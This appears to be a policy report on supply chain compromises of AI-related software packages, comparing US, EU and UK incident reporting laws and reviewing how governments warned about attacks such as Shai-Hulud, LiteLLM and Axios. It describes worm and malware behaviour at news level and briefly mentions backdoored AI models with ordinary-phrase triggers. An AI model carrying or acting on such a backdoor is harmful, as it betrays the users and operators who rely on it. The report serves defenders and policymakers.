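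Vulnerability scanners use CVE numbers to match a company's software against lists of known problems. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are already using, also identifies each flaw by its CVE number. A problem without a CVE number can therefore be missing from the tools that many security teams check daily.

Under the programme's rules, a hijacked LiteLLM release can qualify for an identifier, as the March attack on Trivy did, but a package that an attacker wrote from scratch generally can't. The fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face would probably not have qualified, although its victims, like LiteLLM's, had to replace their passwords. This distinction makes sense for a catalogue of product flaws, but it is mostly an obstacle for someone trying to find infected machines.

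An identifier can also lead users to the wrong remedy. Many tools respond to a vulnerability by recommending the newest version, which is usually right for an accidental flaw, but in the first hours of a hijacking the newest version may be the malicious one. Updating later removes the bad package but doesn't cancel the keys it stole, and the scanner may then show the problem as solved. The record's description can include instructions about credentials, but they only help if someone reads them.

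The programme is already busy with ordinary vulnerabilities. In August, CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time, clearly more than it had been handling a year earlier. Many AI-written reports were wrong in the first months of 2026. They have since become more accurate, but the remaining false ones are harder to recognise. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads the CISA team, was confident that the programme would adapt, but Katie Noble, a programme board member who works at Intel, doubted that it could keep up.

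Giving every malicious package a CVE identifier would make the queue longer, and the identifiers would often come too late for the first response. Responders can begin without one, using the package's name, the affected versions and the files' fingerprints, which is largely how GitHub's malware warnings already work. A CVE identifier is still worth adding afterwards for a hijacked library, because it helps companies that missed the first warning find the bad version in an old container image months later.

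## What the law requires to be reported, and how soon

As of December 2026, Gold Eagle, like most of the US system, depends on voluntary reports. Only federal civilian agencies have to report cyber incidents to CISA. A 2022 law will extend this duty to companies that run critical infrastructure, but the rule implementing it is unfinished. Since September 11, 2026, companies that sell software in the European Union have had to report certain attacks on it within 24 hours.

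### The United States: a duty that has not started

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) followed several major attacks that the government learned about only because companies chose to report them. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) names SolarWinds as one of them. In that supply chain compromise, attackers hid malicious code in updates to a network management product.

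Under CIRCIA, covered organisations will have to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. It was still there on November 10, and there has been no sign of its publication since.

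The Act lists unauthorised access through a supply chain compromise among the incidents that the rule must cover. A power company that lost its cloud credentials to a malicious release would therefore probably have to report the theft. Only victims that run critical infrastructure have to report, so an unpaid maintainer would almost certainly be exempt. It is less clear whether PyPI and Hugging Face would have to report until CISA publishes its final definitions, but PyPI is probably exempt too because a small non-profit runs it.

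To make voluntary reports more useful, CISA introduced a new form on November 9 that asks whether an incident involved malware, deception, hacking or an insider. It describes attackers' methods using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. Mascellino writes that CISA hopes to connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. This could help expose campaigns like TeamPCP's. For that purpose, the most useful detail a victim can report is the exact name and version of the compromised package.

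### The law that protects companies when they share

A separate US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, requires no reporting, but it protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of an attack with the government or each other. After a malicious release, those signs would include the fingerprints of the infected files and the address that received the stolen passwords.

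The law first expired on September 30, 2025. Congress has since renewed it through short extensions attached to spending bills, with several lapses in between. It is now in force under an extension that ends on December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want one that lasts until 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. On December 8, House lawmakers introduced a bill that would fund the government until March 19 and extend the law again, according to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

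Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has refused to allow a long renewal unless it also bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, so the dispute has little to do with software. Paul will lose the chair next year when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak expects his successor to be Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

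The uncertainty seems to have done only modest damage so far. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange information about attacks. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that sharing had not changed much, although new organisations may have been reluctant to start. He also thinks the law's definitions already cover much of what companies need to share about AI but would benefit from an update. For example, a backdoor's trigger may be an ordinary phrase, and a cautious lawyer might not be sure that it counts as a sign of an attack.

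The government wants more reports than the law requires. On December 7, the White House told regulators to look for ways to encourage voluntary sharing of cybersecurity information (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

### The EU's 24-hour rule

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning most hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of the Act applies from December 11, 2027, but its reporting duties for manufacturers, including software companies, began on September 11, 2026.

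Manufacturers must report any vulnerability in their product that attackers are already using and any "severe incident", which includes any incident that could put malicious code into the product or its users' systems. A hijacked release clearly qualifies as a severe incident, so there is no need to settle whether it is a vulnerability, as there might be when requesting a CVE identifier.

The manufacturer reports in three steps. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a severe incident, it sends an early warning, which can be very short but must state whether it suspects a malicious act and, where relevant, in which EU countries the product is available. Within 72 hours, it adds a first assessment, the measures it has taken and the measures users can take. A final report on the cause and the damage follows within a month of the second report. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report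 is due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available.

All three reports go through one website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In September, Markovic (2026) confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the site was working. Each report normally goes simultaneously to ENISA and to the national response team (CSIRT) of the country where the manufacturer makes its security decisions. That CSIRT then passes it to the CSIRTs in every other EU country where the product is available. A company with no main establishment in the EU reports through the country of its EU representative or, failing that, the country of its importer, its distributor or most of its users.

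The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, what happened and what they can do about it. The law doesn't say within how many hours. If the manufacturer is too slow, the response team may warn users itself. After consulting the manufacturer, the team can also inform the public or require the manufacturer to do so. These powers could be useful when nobody can reach the maintainer.

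The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty to report covers products sold before the law took effect, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. The duty applies only to problems the manufacturer knows about, so a company doesn't have to search its old products for others.

### Volunteers, foundations and repositories

The EU's duties apply only to products supplied commercially. A developer who publishes a library for free and earns nothing from it is not a manufacturer, even if large companies build it into their products or contribute to its development. Accepting donations doesn't change this unless the developer intends to make a profit.

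The company behind LiteLLM has paying customers, so it is probably a manufacturer. Microsoft's Agent Framework is more debatable. It is free to use, but the law also treats software as commercial when its maker uses it as a platform for selling other services, and Microsoft sells the cloud services on which many agents built with the framework run.

"Open-source software stewards" fall between companies and volunteers. They are organisations, often foundations, that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. They have to report exploited vulnerabilities as far as they are involved in developing the software, and severe incidents only as far as these affect systems they provide for its development. A foundation would have to report a break-in to its build servers, but might have nothing to report if someone stole a volunteer's publishing token and uploaded a malicious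 release from another computer.

It is also unclear whether stewards have to report yet. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a starting date of September 11, 2026 for manufacturers but none for stewards. Stewards' duties are in a separate article, so those duties may not begin until December 2027, when most of the law applies.

Package registries are mostly exempt, because the European Union decided that hosting software on an open repository is not the same as selling it. A registry that supplied software commercially would count as a distributor and would have to inform the authorities of a serious risk without undue delay, but the 24-hour limit would not apply. PyPI is run by a non-profit and is almost certainly exempt as a host. Hugging Face sells services, so its exemption is less certain.

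Altered weights are also hard to classify, because the law regulates hardware and software, and a weights file may contain only numbers. The law does cover a commercial product that contains the model. A backdoor in that model could count as a severe incident even without malicious code, because the definition also includes damage to a product's ability to protect important data or functions.

Anyone may report voluntarily, including a researcher who finds a malicious release. The response team then has to inform the manufacturer, which could alert an attacker who is reading the manufacturer's messages. The team may handle compulsory reports before voluntary ones. None of these steps requires anyone to tell the registry.

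### NIS2, the AI Act and the United Kingdom

The Cyber Resilience Act mainly concerns software makers, while another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, concerns the organisations that use the software. Article 23 of NIS2 requires companies and public bodies in important sectors, such as energy, health and transport, to report significant incidents in their own systems to their national response team or regulator. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. NIS2 also covers medium-sized and larger cloud companies, which might include a big model repository, but it does not cover volunteer maintainers.

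Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must report serious incidents to a national authority. They normally have up to 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious incident means actual harm, such as harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Stolen passwords alone would not usually qualify, but a backdoored model that unlawfully rejected applicants could. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, so some providers may not have to comply yet. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

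In the United Kingdom, regulations from 2018 require operators of essential services to report serious incidents to their industry's regulator within 72 hours. Larger cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces report to the Information Commissioner. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would also require a first notice within 24 hours. These rules don't apply to unpaid maintainers or, most likely, to a non-profit registry. A large commercial model repository might count as a cloud provider.

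| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US, rule pending) | Critical infrastructure organisations | Serious incident, or ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom |
| 2015 information-sharing law (US) | Nobody | — | Government or other companies | — |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers; stewards to a lesser extent | Exploited vulnerability or severe incident | National response team and ENISA | 24 hours |
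| NIS2 (EU) | Organisations in important sectors | Significant incident in their own systems | National response team or regulator | 24 hours |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious harm | National authority | Usually 15 days |
| 2018 regulations (UK) | Essential services, larger digital providers | Serious incident in their own systems | Regulator | 72 hours |

### A release withdrawn after three hours

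Suppose attackers publish a malicious release of an AI library at 09:00 on a Monday. The company that maintains the library learns of it at 11:00, and the registry blocks the release at noon. At 09:00 on Tuesday, an energy company discovers that one of its pipelines installed the release and that the attackers used credentials stolen through it to enter the company's systems. The table assumes that each law applies and that everyone reports at the last permitted moment.

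| Report | Clock starts | Deadline | Time since the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, early warning | Monday 11:00 | Tuesday 11:00 | 23 hours |
| Cyber Resilience Act, second report | Monday 11:00 | Thursday 11:00 | 71 hours |
| NIS2, early warning | Tuesday 09:00 | Wednesday 09:00 | 45 hours |
| NIS2, second report | Tuesday 09:00 | Friday 09:00 | 93 hours |
| CIRCIA, once the rule applies | Tuesday 09:00 | Friday 09:00 | 93 hours |
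| UK regulations | Tuesday 09:00 | Friday 09:00 | 93 hours |

The AI Act's deadline would come later still, and only if the attack had caused serious harm through a high-risk system.

Every report arrives after the downloads have stopped. Even if the library's company had learned of the attack at the moment of the upload, its first report would still have been due 21 hours after the block. The EU laws require reports "without undue delay", so many should come sooner, but a report would have to reach the registry within an hour of the company's discovery to prevent any downloads.

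A report on Tuesday can still help find victims, since many will not yet have cleaned their machines or replaced their passwords. Once the first response team has passed the report on, teams in other countries can warn organisations that missed the first alerts. But the early warning may not name the affected versions or the hours when they were available, so the library's public notice would need to give users these details well before the second report is due on Thursday.

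The energy company's report adds where the malware ran and what the attackers did next, which the library's company can't know. If the same address or the same kind of stolen key appears in several such reports, investigators can warn others to look for it.

Early reports can also prevent the next compromise. Aqua Security identified the attack on Trivy on the evening of March 19, 2026. If the EU's rule had applied then, the early warning would have been due more than three days before the attackers used LiteLLM's publishing token. But the attack was already public, so the warning would have helped only if somebody had used it to contact projects that ran Trivy. A 24-hour deadline is also too slow to stop thieves who act as fast as LiteLLM's October attacker.

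### Arguments for and against compulsory reporting

Compulsory reporting gives a government a more complete picture of attacks than voluntary reporting does. Voluntary reports come from organisations that have security staff and lawyers willing to let them speak, and these may not be the organisations that suffered most. If victims in the main industries had been obliged to report the March attack on LiteLLM, officials could at least have estimated how many credentials those industries lost. Reporting also matters to other organisations because "one organization's detection is another's protection", as Chris Butera, a senior CISA official quoted by Mascellino, put it. However, companies that never noticed the malware could not have reported it, even if the law had required them to.

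The burden of reporting is a serious objection when it falls on volunteers, who would be writing to officials when they most need to secure their project. The EU has largely answered this objection by exempting them. Small companies must still report, but they can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, and response teams are required to help them. Because volunteers are exempt, an attack on a popular library with no company behind it may produce no compulsory report from its publisher. Officials would then hear of it from victims, researchers or the news.

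Larger companies complain more about duplicate reports. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that works with utilities, notes that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. Many comments on CISA's proposed rule asked for less duplication. According to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said in September that the final rule had received "a lot of attention" to make it fit existing requirements. The rule has not been published yet, so its fit with those requirements can't be checked.

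A supply chain compromise also causes duplication because thousands of organisations may report the same attack. If each of the 2,500 or more organisations in CloudSEK's evidence on TeamPCP had filed the three reports that NIS2 requires, officials would have received at least 7,500 documents about one group of attackers. To get value from them, officials would need software that could sort them by package and version, because the reports would be close to useless if people had to read them one by one.

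Reports could also leak. A list of companies that lost credentials, showing which have not yet replaced them, would help another attacker find targets. The EU allows response teams to delay passing on a report in exceptional cases, and CISA can protect voluntary reports from public disclosure, but neither measure would stop someone who broke into the database. Officials can limit the harm by immediately publishing the affected package, versions and times while keeping the victims' names confidential.

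## What agencies have done in real incidents and exercises

In three well-documented compromises of 2025 and 2026, the first public US government notice came nine, 20 and 100 days after the attackers' first upload. The registries had removed the malicious releases long before then. An agency in the United Arab Emirates or Singapore had warned about each attack within three days.

### When governments warned the public

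| Attack | First malicious upload (UTC) | First public warning | Removal | Earliest government notice | First US notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud | September 14, 2025, 17:58 | September 15 | Spread had slowed by September 16 | UAE, September 17 | CISA, September 23 |
| LiteLLM | March 24, 2026, 10:39 | March 24, 11:48 | March 24, about 13:11 | UAE, March 25 | FBI, July 2 |
| Axios | March 31, 2026, about 01:00 | March 31 | Within 3 hours | Singapore, April 1 | CISA, April 20 |
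| Nx Console and Megalodon | Probably about May 18, 2026 | — | — | CISA, May 28 | CISA, May 28 |

Other governments may have published earlier notices, and CISA or the FBI may have warned some organisations privately. In its bulletin on Nx Console and Megalodon, CISA gives no upload or removal times but tells organisations to look especially at changes made after May 18.

### Shai-Hulud, September 2025

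Shai-Hulud was a worm on npm and an ancestor of the one that reached Mistral AI's library in May 2026. ReversingLabs traced it to a package called rxnt-authentication. When a developer installed an infected package, the malware searched the machine for an npm publishing token. If it found one, it copied itself into the 20 most popular packages it could publish with that token and released new versions of them. It also collected GitHub and cloud credentials and posted them in public GitHub repositories.

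By September 16, Krebs on Security (2025) had reported at least 187 infected packages, which briefly included at least 25 managed by CrowdStrike, a security company. GitHub, which owns npm, had learned of the attack on September 14. *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* reports that GitHub removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that contained known signs of the malware. Blocking uploads matters more against a worm than against an ordinary malicious release, because a worm can publish more copies through every developer it infects. A researcher at Aikido told Krebs on September 16 that no new packages had been infected for about six hours.

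The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack* (2025) followed on September 17. CISA's own alert, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), came on the evening of September 23, when the emergency was mostly over but many victims still had to clean up. CISA rightly told them to search the files that record exactly which package versions a project uses, look for cached copies and replace all developer credentials immediately. It cited the security firms StepSecurity, Socket and Unit 42 as its sources for the facts about the attack.

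CISA recommended going back to "known safe releases" from before September 16, but the worm had been infecting packages since September 14, so someone who went by the date without checking the version could have chosen an infected release. According to the UAE's advisory, the largest burst, of nearly 100 packages, came at 01:14 UTC on September 16. CISA also advised blocking webhook.site, the public service that had received stolen data. The attackers' address there had apparently stopped working a week earlier because it received too much traffic, but searching old network logs for it could still reveal victims.

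The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, which runs the vulnerability-reporting platform VINCE, handled the worm much as it would handle an accidental flaw. Its note, *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025), shows that the team notified GitHub and CrowdStrike on September 24, ten days after GitHub first heard of the attack. The team published the note on September 29 and described the number of infected packages as still growing. On October 23, GitHub formally replied that it had resolved the incident. The note gives good long-term advice on protecting publishing credentials, but the team's procedure could not have helped stop the worm.

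A slow US alert can also delay other countries' alerts. NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) has the same title as CISA's alert and nearly the same description of the malware. It appeared six days after CISA's alert and 15 days after the first infected package.

### Axios, March 2026

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests, unrelated to the news outlet. AI applications written in JavaScript can depend on it, although it isn't an AI library. Its users needed the same kind of help as LiteLLM's users.

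On March 31, 2026, attackers used the lead maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of Axios, at about 01:00 UTC according to Tenable. They left the library's code unchanged but added a dependency called plain-crypto-js. Its installation script downloaded a program that gave the attackers remote control of the machine. StepSecurity was the first to flag the compromise publicly, according to VPNCentral's *CISA warns Axios npm compromise delivered a RAT*.

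Vanderlee and Carrera (2026), in *Batten Down Your Packages*, report that the malicious versions were gone from npm within three hours. The library has more than 100 million downloads a week, so a three-hour window would normally see about 1.8 million:

100 million ÷ 168 hours × 3 hours ≈ 1.8 million

Many of those downloads would have been older, safe versions. Still, Google's incident responders, for whom Vanderlee and Carrera write, helped affected customers in at least 13 countries and 15 industries.

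The next day, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026) listed the bad versions, the safe ones to return to, and the files the malware left on Windows, macOS and Linux. It told organisations to assume they might have been compromised and to replace their credentials. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) gave much the same instructions 19 days later.

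CISA told organisations to replace every secret they had given to pipeline jobs that ran on temporary machines. These machines may exist for only a few minutes, so nobody can inspect them afterwards. CISA also gave the exact settings that stop npm from running installation scripts and make it ignore releases less than seven days old.

The alert also reached people who don't follow software security news. WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among water utilities, forwarded it to members about two hours after CISA sent it. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Cyber Alert for Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) explained what Axios was and how widely other software uses it. Few water utilities are likely to read StepSecurity's posts, but many run software built with npm packages. Reaching organizations like these was probably the most valuable thing CISA's notice did, and CISA could have sent it on April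 1.

Other public bodies can do the same. When a new version of Shai-Hulud spread in November 2025, NHS England warned the English health service about it. Even a hospital with no developers of its own would want to know that this version could delete all the files in a user's home folder if it failed to steal credentials or send them out.

Registries and toolmakers later made some of CISA's advice unnecessary by changing their defaults. In July 2026, version 12 of npm turned off installation scripts by default, and Dependabot began waiting three days before proposing ordinary updates. CISA had asked each organisation to change such settings itself. A new default protects everyone who installs the new version, including people who never saw the alert.

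### Nx Console and Megalodon, May 2026

CISA's next notice, *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories* (2026), covers two campaigns. It describes how attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, an add-on for the code editor VS Code. The editor updates its add-ons automatically, so developers could receive the malware without installing anything themselves. One victim was a GitHub employee, whose device the attackers used to copy GitHub's internal repositories.

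GitHub runs npm and publishes malware warnings for several registries, so this was an attack on one of the main responders. Nothing in CISA's bulletin suggests that the attackers disrupted npm or the warnings. But a national system that relied on a single company to confirm attacks and block downloads could lose both abilities if attackers compromised that company.

In the Megalodon campaign, an attacker added instructions to the build pipelines of public GitHub projects to collect their secrets. CISA advised project owners to look for changes from accounts with names such as "build-bot" and "auto-ci", which could pass for routine automated work.

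CISA also added the malicious Nx Console release to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, under a CVE identifier.

The bulletin recommended waiting "at least three hours" before installing a new package. Five weeks earlier, CISA had recommended seven days, and it did not explain the change. A three-hour wait would have been just long enough to avoid both LiteLLM compromises and the Axios one, but it would fail against about half of the malicious releases in *A Difference Without a Distinction*. The two recommendations don't strictly contradict each other, since three hours is a minimum, but an organisation that read only the later one would be much less well protected.

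### TeamPCP and the FBI's notice

CISA responded to part of the March 2026 campaign fairly quickly. It added the Trivy compromise to its catalogue on March 26, according to the security company NopalCyber (2026). That was a week after the attack on Trivy and two days after the one on LiteLLM. But the entry was for Trivy, so a company that used LiteLLM but not Trivy might have seen no reason to act on it.

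The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Supply Chain Compromise of LiteLLM via TeamPCP Campaign* (2026) is dated March 25, one day after the attack. It lists the two bad versions, the fingerprints of the malicious files, and the steps for removing the disguised program from a single machine or a whole Kubernetes cluster. Its only reference is an analysis by the security firm JFrog. The council apparently published so quickly by summarising that analysis instead of doing its own.

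The council's quick warning had a small drawback, but it was still far better than none. The council told users to return to a verified safe version, but LiteLLM did not publish its list of verified versions until March 27. For two days, users had to judge for themselves which older version to trust.

On March 27, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) listed Trivy, LiteLLM, Checkmarx, telnyx and the infected npm packages together, with links to the affected projects' updates or to a researcher's analysis. The list was valuable because it showed that the attacks were part of one campaign, which US officials would need to know before treating them as one significant incident under PPD-41.

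The first US notice to name LiteLLM seems to be the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), which the bureau coordinated with CISA and published on July 2. The FBI took the technical details from an earlier report by Unit 42, and the UAE had published two of the file fingerprints for LiteLLM 99 days before the notice. The notice doesn't list LiteLLM's affected versions. In it, the FBI tells organisations to replace credentials that were accessible during the periods in "the campaign timeline above", but its text contains no such timeline, so victims had to look up the dates elsewhere.

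The FBI provided information that the early warnings could not. It described TeamPCP as a criminal group that published victims' names, threatened to release stolen data and worked with other groups. It warned that those partners would probably keep using stolen credentials long after the original attack, so a company that had never finished replacing its keys still had good reason to do so in July. The FBI also asked victims for pipeline logs, package versions and ransom demands, which registries and security firms often can't get.

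The FBI's list of identifiers for the group includes the one for the malicious Nx Console release, which CISA had not attributed to anyone in May. Google's analysts publicly attributed the Axios compromise to a North Korean group, but CISA did not attribute it to anyone in its alert.

Attribution makes little difference on the first day of cleanup, because responders have to remove the same files and replace the same keys whoever wrote the malware. It matters more afterwards, when a victim of TeamPCP should prepare for extortion, while a victim of a state-backed group may need to look for a quieter intruder. Attribution is also getting harder. Unit 42 reports that the source code of TeamPCP's worm became public on May 12 and that others have already copied it, so similar malware no longer points clearly to TeamPCP.

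### What CISA learned from practising

CISA had prepared for attacks on open-source software before any of these incidents. In March 2024 it held a two-day meeting with registries, foundations, companies and other agencies, with a tabletop exercise on the second day. OpenSSF (2024), a Linux Foundation project on open-source security, describes a scenario in which a flaw in a widely used software build tool affects critical infrastructure, the only quick fix would remove a function people need, and someone is targeting the maintainers.

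The participants found that large projects usually had a way to receive reports, but many of the organisations using the software didn't know how to send one. Projects that were ready for reports generally knew how to check whether a problem was real and whether it was theirs. They were less prepared to remove a function, since they can normally fix a flaw without doing so. That finding applies to a quarantine like the one on LiteLLM, which also blocked safe versions.

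*Lessons from XZ Utils*, a CISA post by Cable and Black, reports that exercise participants better understood afterward how the agency could help companies and non-profits coordinate. A real case followed within weeks. An attacker had spent years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, and had then hidden malicious code in it. A developer noticed the code before it could do much harm. CISA published an alert on March 29, 2024, the day the discovery became public, and worked with open-source developers to assess the damage.

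CISA (2024) released the exercise as a template that any organisation can fill in with its own name and date. The Apache Software Foundation later ran it with 30 of its developers, members and officers, and two CISA employees led the session. In *CISA Tabletop Exercise Tests Open Source Security Response Procedures*, Proffitt describes how groups received news of one imaginary day at a time and decided how to react. Outside pressure soon made it difficult to follow the foundation's normal process for fixing and releasing software. Participants also learned that CISA could help organisations communicate if their usual channels broke down.

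Apache had responded to the real attack on Trivy by the next day. The exercise may have helped, but the foundation probably learned more from handling Log4Shell, a severe flaw in one of its own libraries, in 2021.

Like Gold Eagle, the exercises had the weakness of centring on accidental flaws. Apache's scenario spanned several fictional weeks, whereas LiteLLM's October attacker was trying out stolen credentials the same day. A better exercise for this kind of attack would last one afternoon and begin with a stranger's warning while the maintainer was asleep. It would also have to include the organisations that need to replace their credentials, because that step has been the slowest part of real responses.

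In 2024, CISA ran two exercises on AI security incidents with other agencies and AI companies, and used them to write a playbook that it published in January 2025. The playbook explains what companies can voluntarily tell CISA about an incident or vulnerability in an AI system, and how the agency would pass the information on. This process would suit a report of an altered model reasonably well, but it depends on CISA having staff who can receive and understand such a report.

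The registries' part of the 2024 work has lasted best. CISA announced that year that PyPI was building tools for reporting malware quickly. PyPI has since introduced them, and npm adopted trusted publishing in July 2025. It is unclear how much of CISA's own part survives. CISA promised a channel for sharing information with the operators of open-source infrastructure, but Cable and Black have both left the agency, and no published account of the later attacks mentions registries using the channel.

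### Did staff cuts slow CISA down?

The cuts at CISA began in early 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the agency laid off at least 200 people that year, including members of the team that tests infrastructure operators' defences, and in March a judge ordered it to rehire many of those affected. The administration then proposed cutting CISA's budget by $491 million, or 17%. By May 2026 the agency had lost roughly a third of its workforce, Axios reported in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The next budget proposal would have removed up to 766 more positions, although CISA's acting director was by then planning to hire over 300 people, and the agency's hiring plans have grown since.

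The losses fell heavily on CISA's work with outsiders. ASIS International's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes* cites a report that CISA had laid off almost everyone in the division responsible for partnerships with companies and other organisations. CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025, and the agency had not found a replacement by May 2026. An industry source told a news outlet that companies had more trouble working out whom to share information with at CISA. That could be damaging during an attack on an AI library, because a researcher may have only a few minutes to spare for calling the government.

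The dates of CISA's notices are weaker evidence that the cuts slowed it down. CISA published an alert on XZ Utils within a day in 2024, before the cuts. Afterwards, it took nine days to publish one on Shai-Hulud and 20 days on Axios. But XZ Utils is only one case, and officials had a chance to prepare because the person who discovered the compromise had told software distributors before going public. The delay also fell from 20 days for Axios to about ten for Nx Console, with no sign of a large increase in staff in between. Some experts quoted by the news outlet had doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure even before it lost staff.

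A shortage of analysts can't fully explain the delays either. The notices from the UAE and Singapore and CISA's alerts all relied on research that security firms had already published. One person on duty, with permission to publish, could have sent a short warning about Axios on the first day and added detailed advice later. CISA may have lacked that person, it may have required too many approvals, or its managers may have thought the firms' warnings were enough. Hiring more staff would solve only the first of these problems.

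### Who examines the response afterwards

The US Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to bring officials and private experts together to investigate major incidents and publish their findings. In a 2024 report, the board blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft for a Chinese break-in to US officials' email. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, along with those of its other advisory committees. The board never finished its investigation of Chinese break-ins at US telephone companies.

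Companies have partly filled the gap. LiteLLM, GitHub, Nx and the maintainers of the Axios library all published accounts of what went wrong, and some are very frank. But a company's account usually covers only its own systems. Nobody has published a study of why the FBI's notice on TeamPCP took 100 days, or of how many federal agencies had installed the malicious versions of LiteLLM. A review board could ask the agencies themselves and compare cases.

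Congress has two proposals for a new body. One is a bill Senator Ed Markey introduced in September 2026 to create a federal board that would investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A board with that focus might not examine an attack like the one on LiteLLM, where AI software was the target and the attackers may have worked largely by hand.

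In November, after a series of technology outages, lawmakers from both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that lawmakers also want closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. A board that covers both kinds of incident would suit supply chain compromises better, because investigators wouldn't first have to decide whether an attack counted as an AI incident.

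A board would not help during an attack, and its reports could take many months. The old board also could not demand documents, so it relied on companies to cooperate. These are good reasons to give a new board a few narrow questions and access to agencies' records, but not to go without reviews. Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, made a broader appeal to two House subcommittees in December. Leiserson, who leads the cybersecurity centre at the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, used three recent cyber incidents and an outage to argue that Congress needs to "shore up our institutions".
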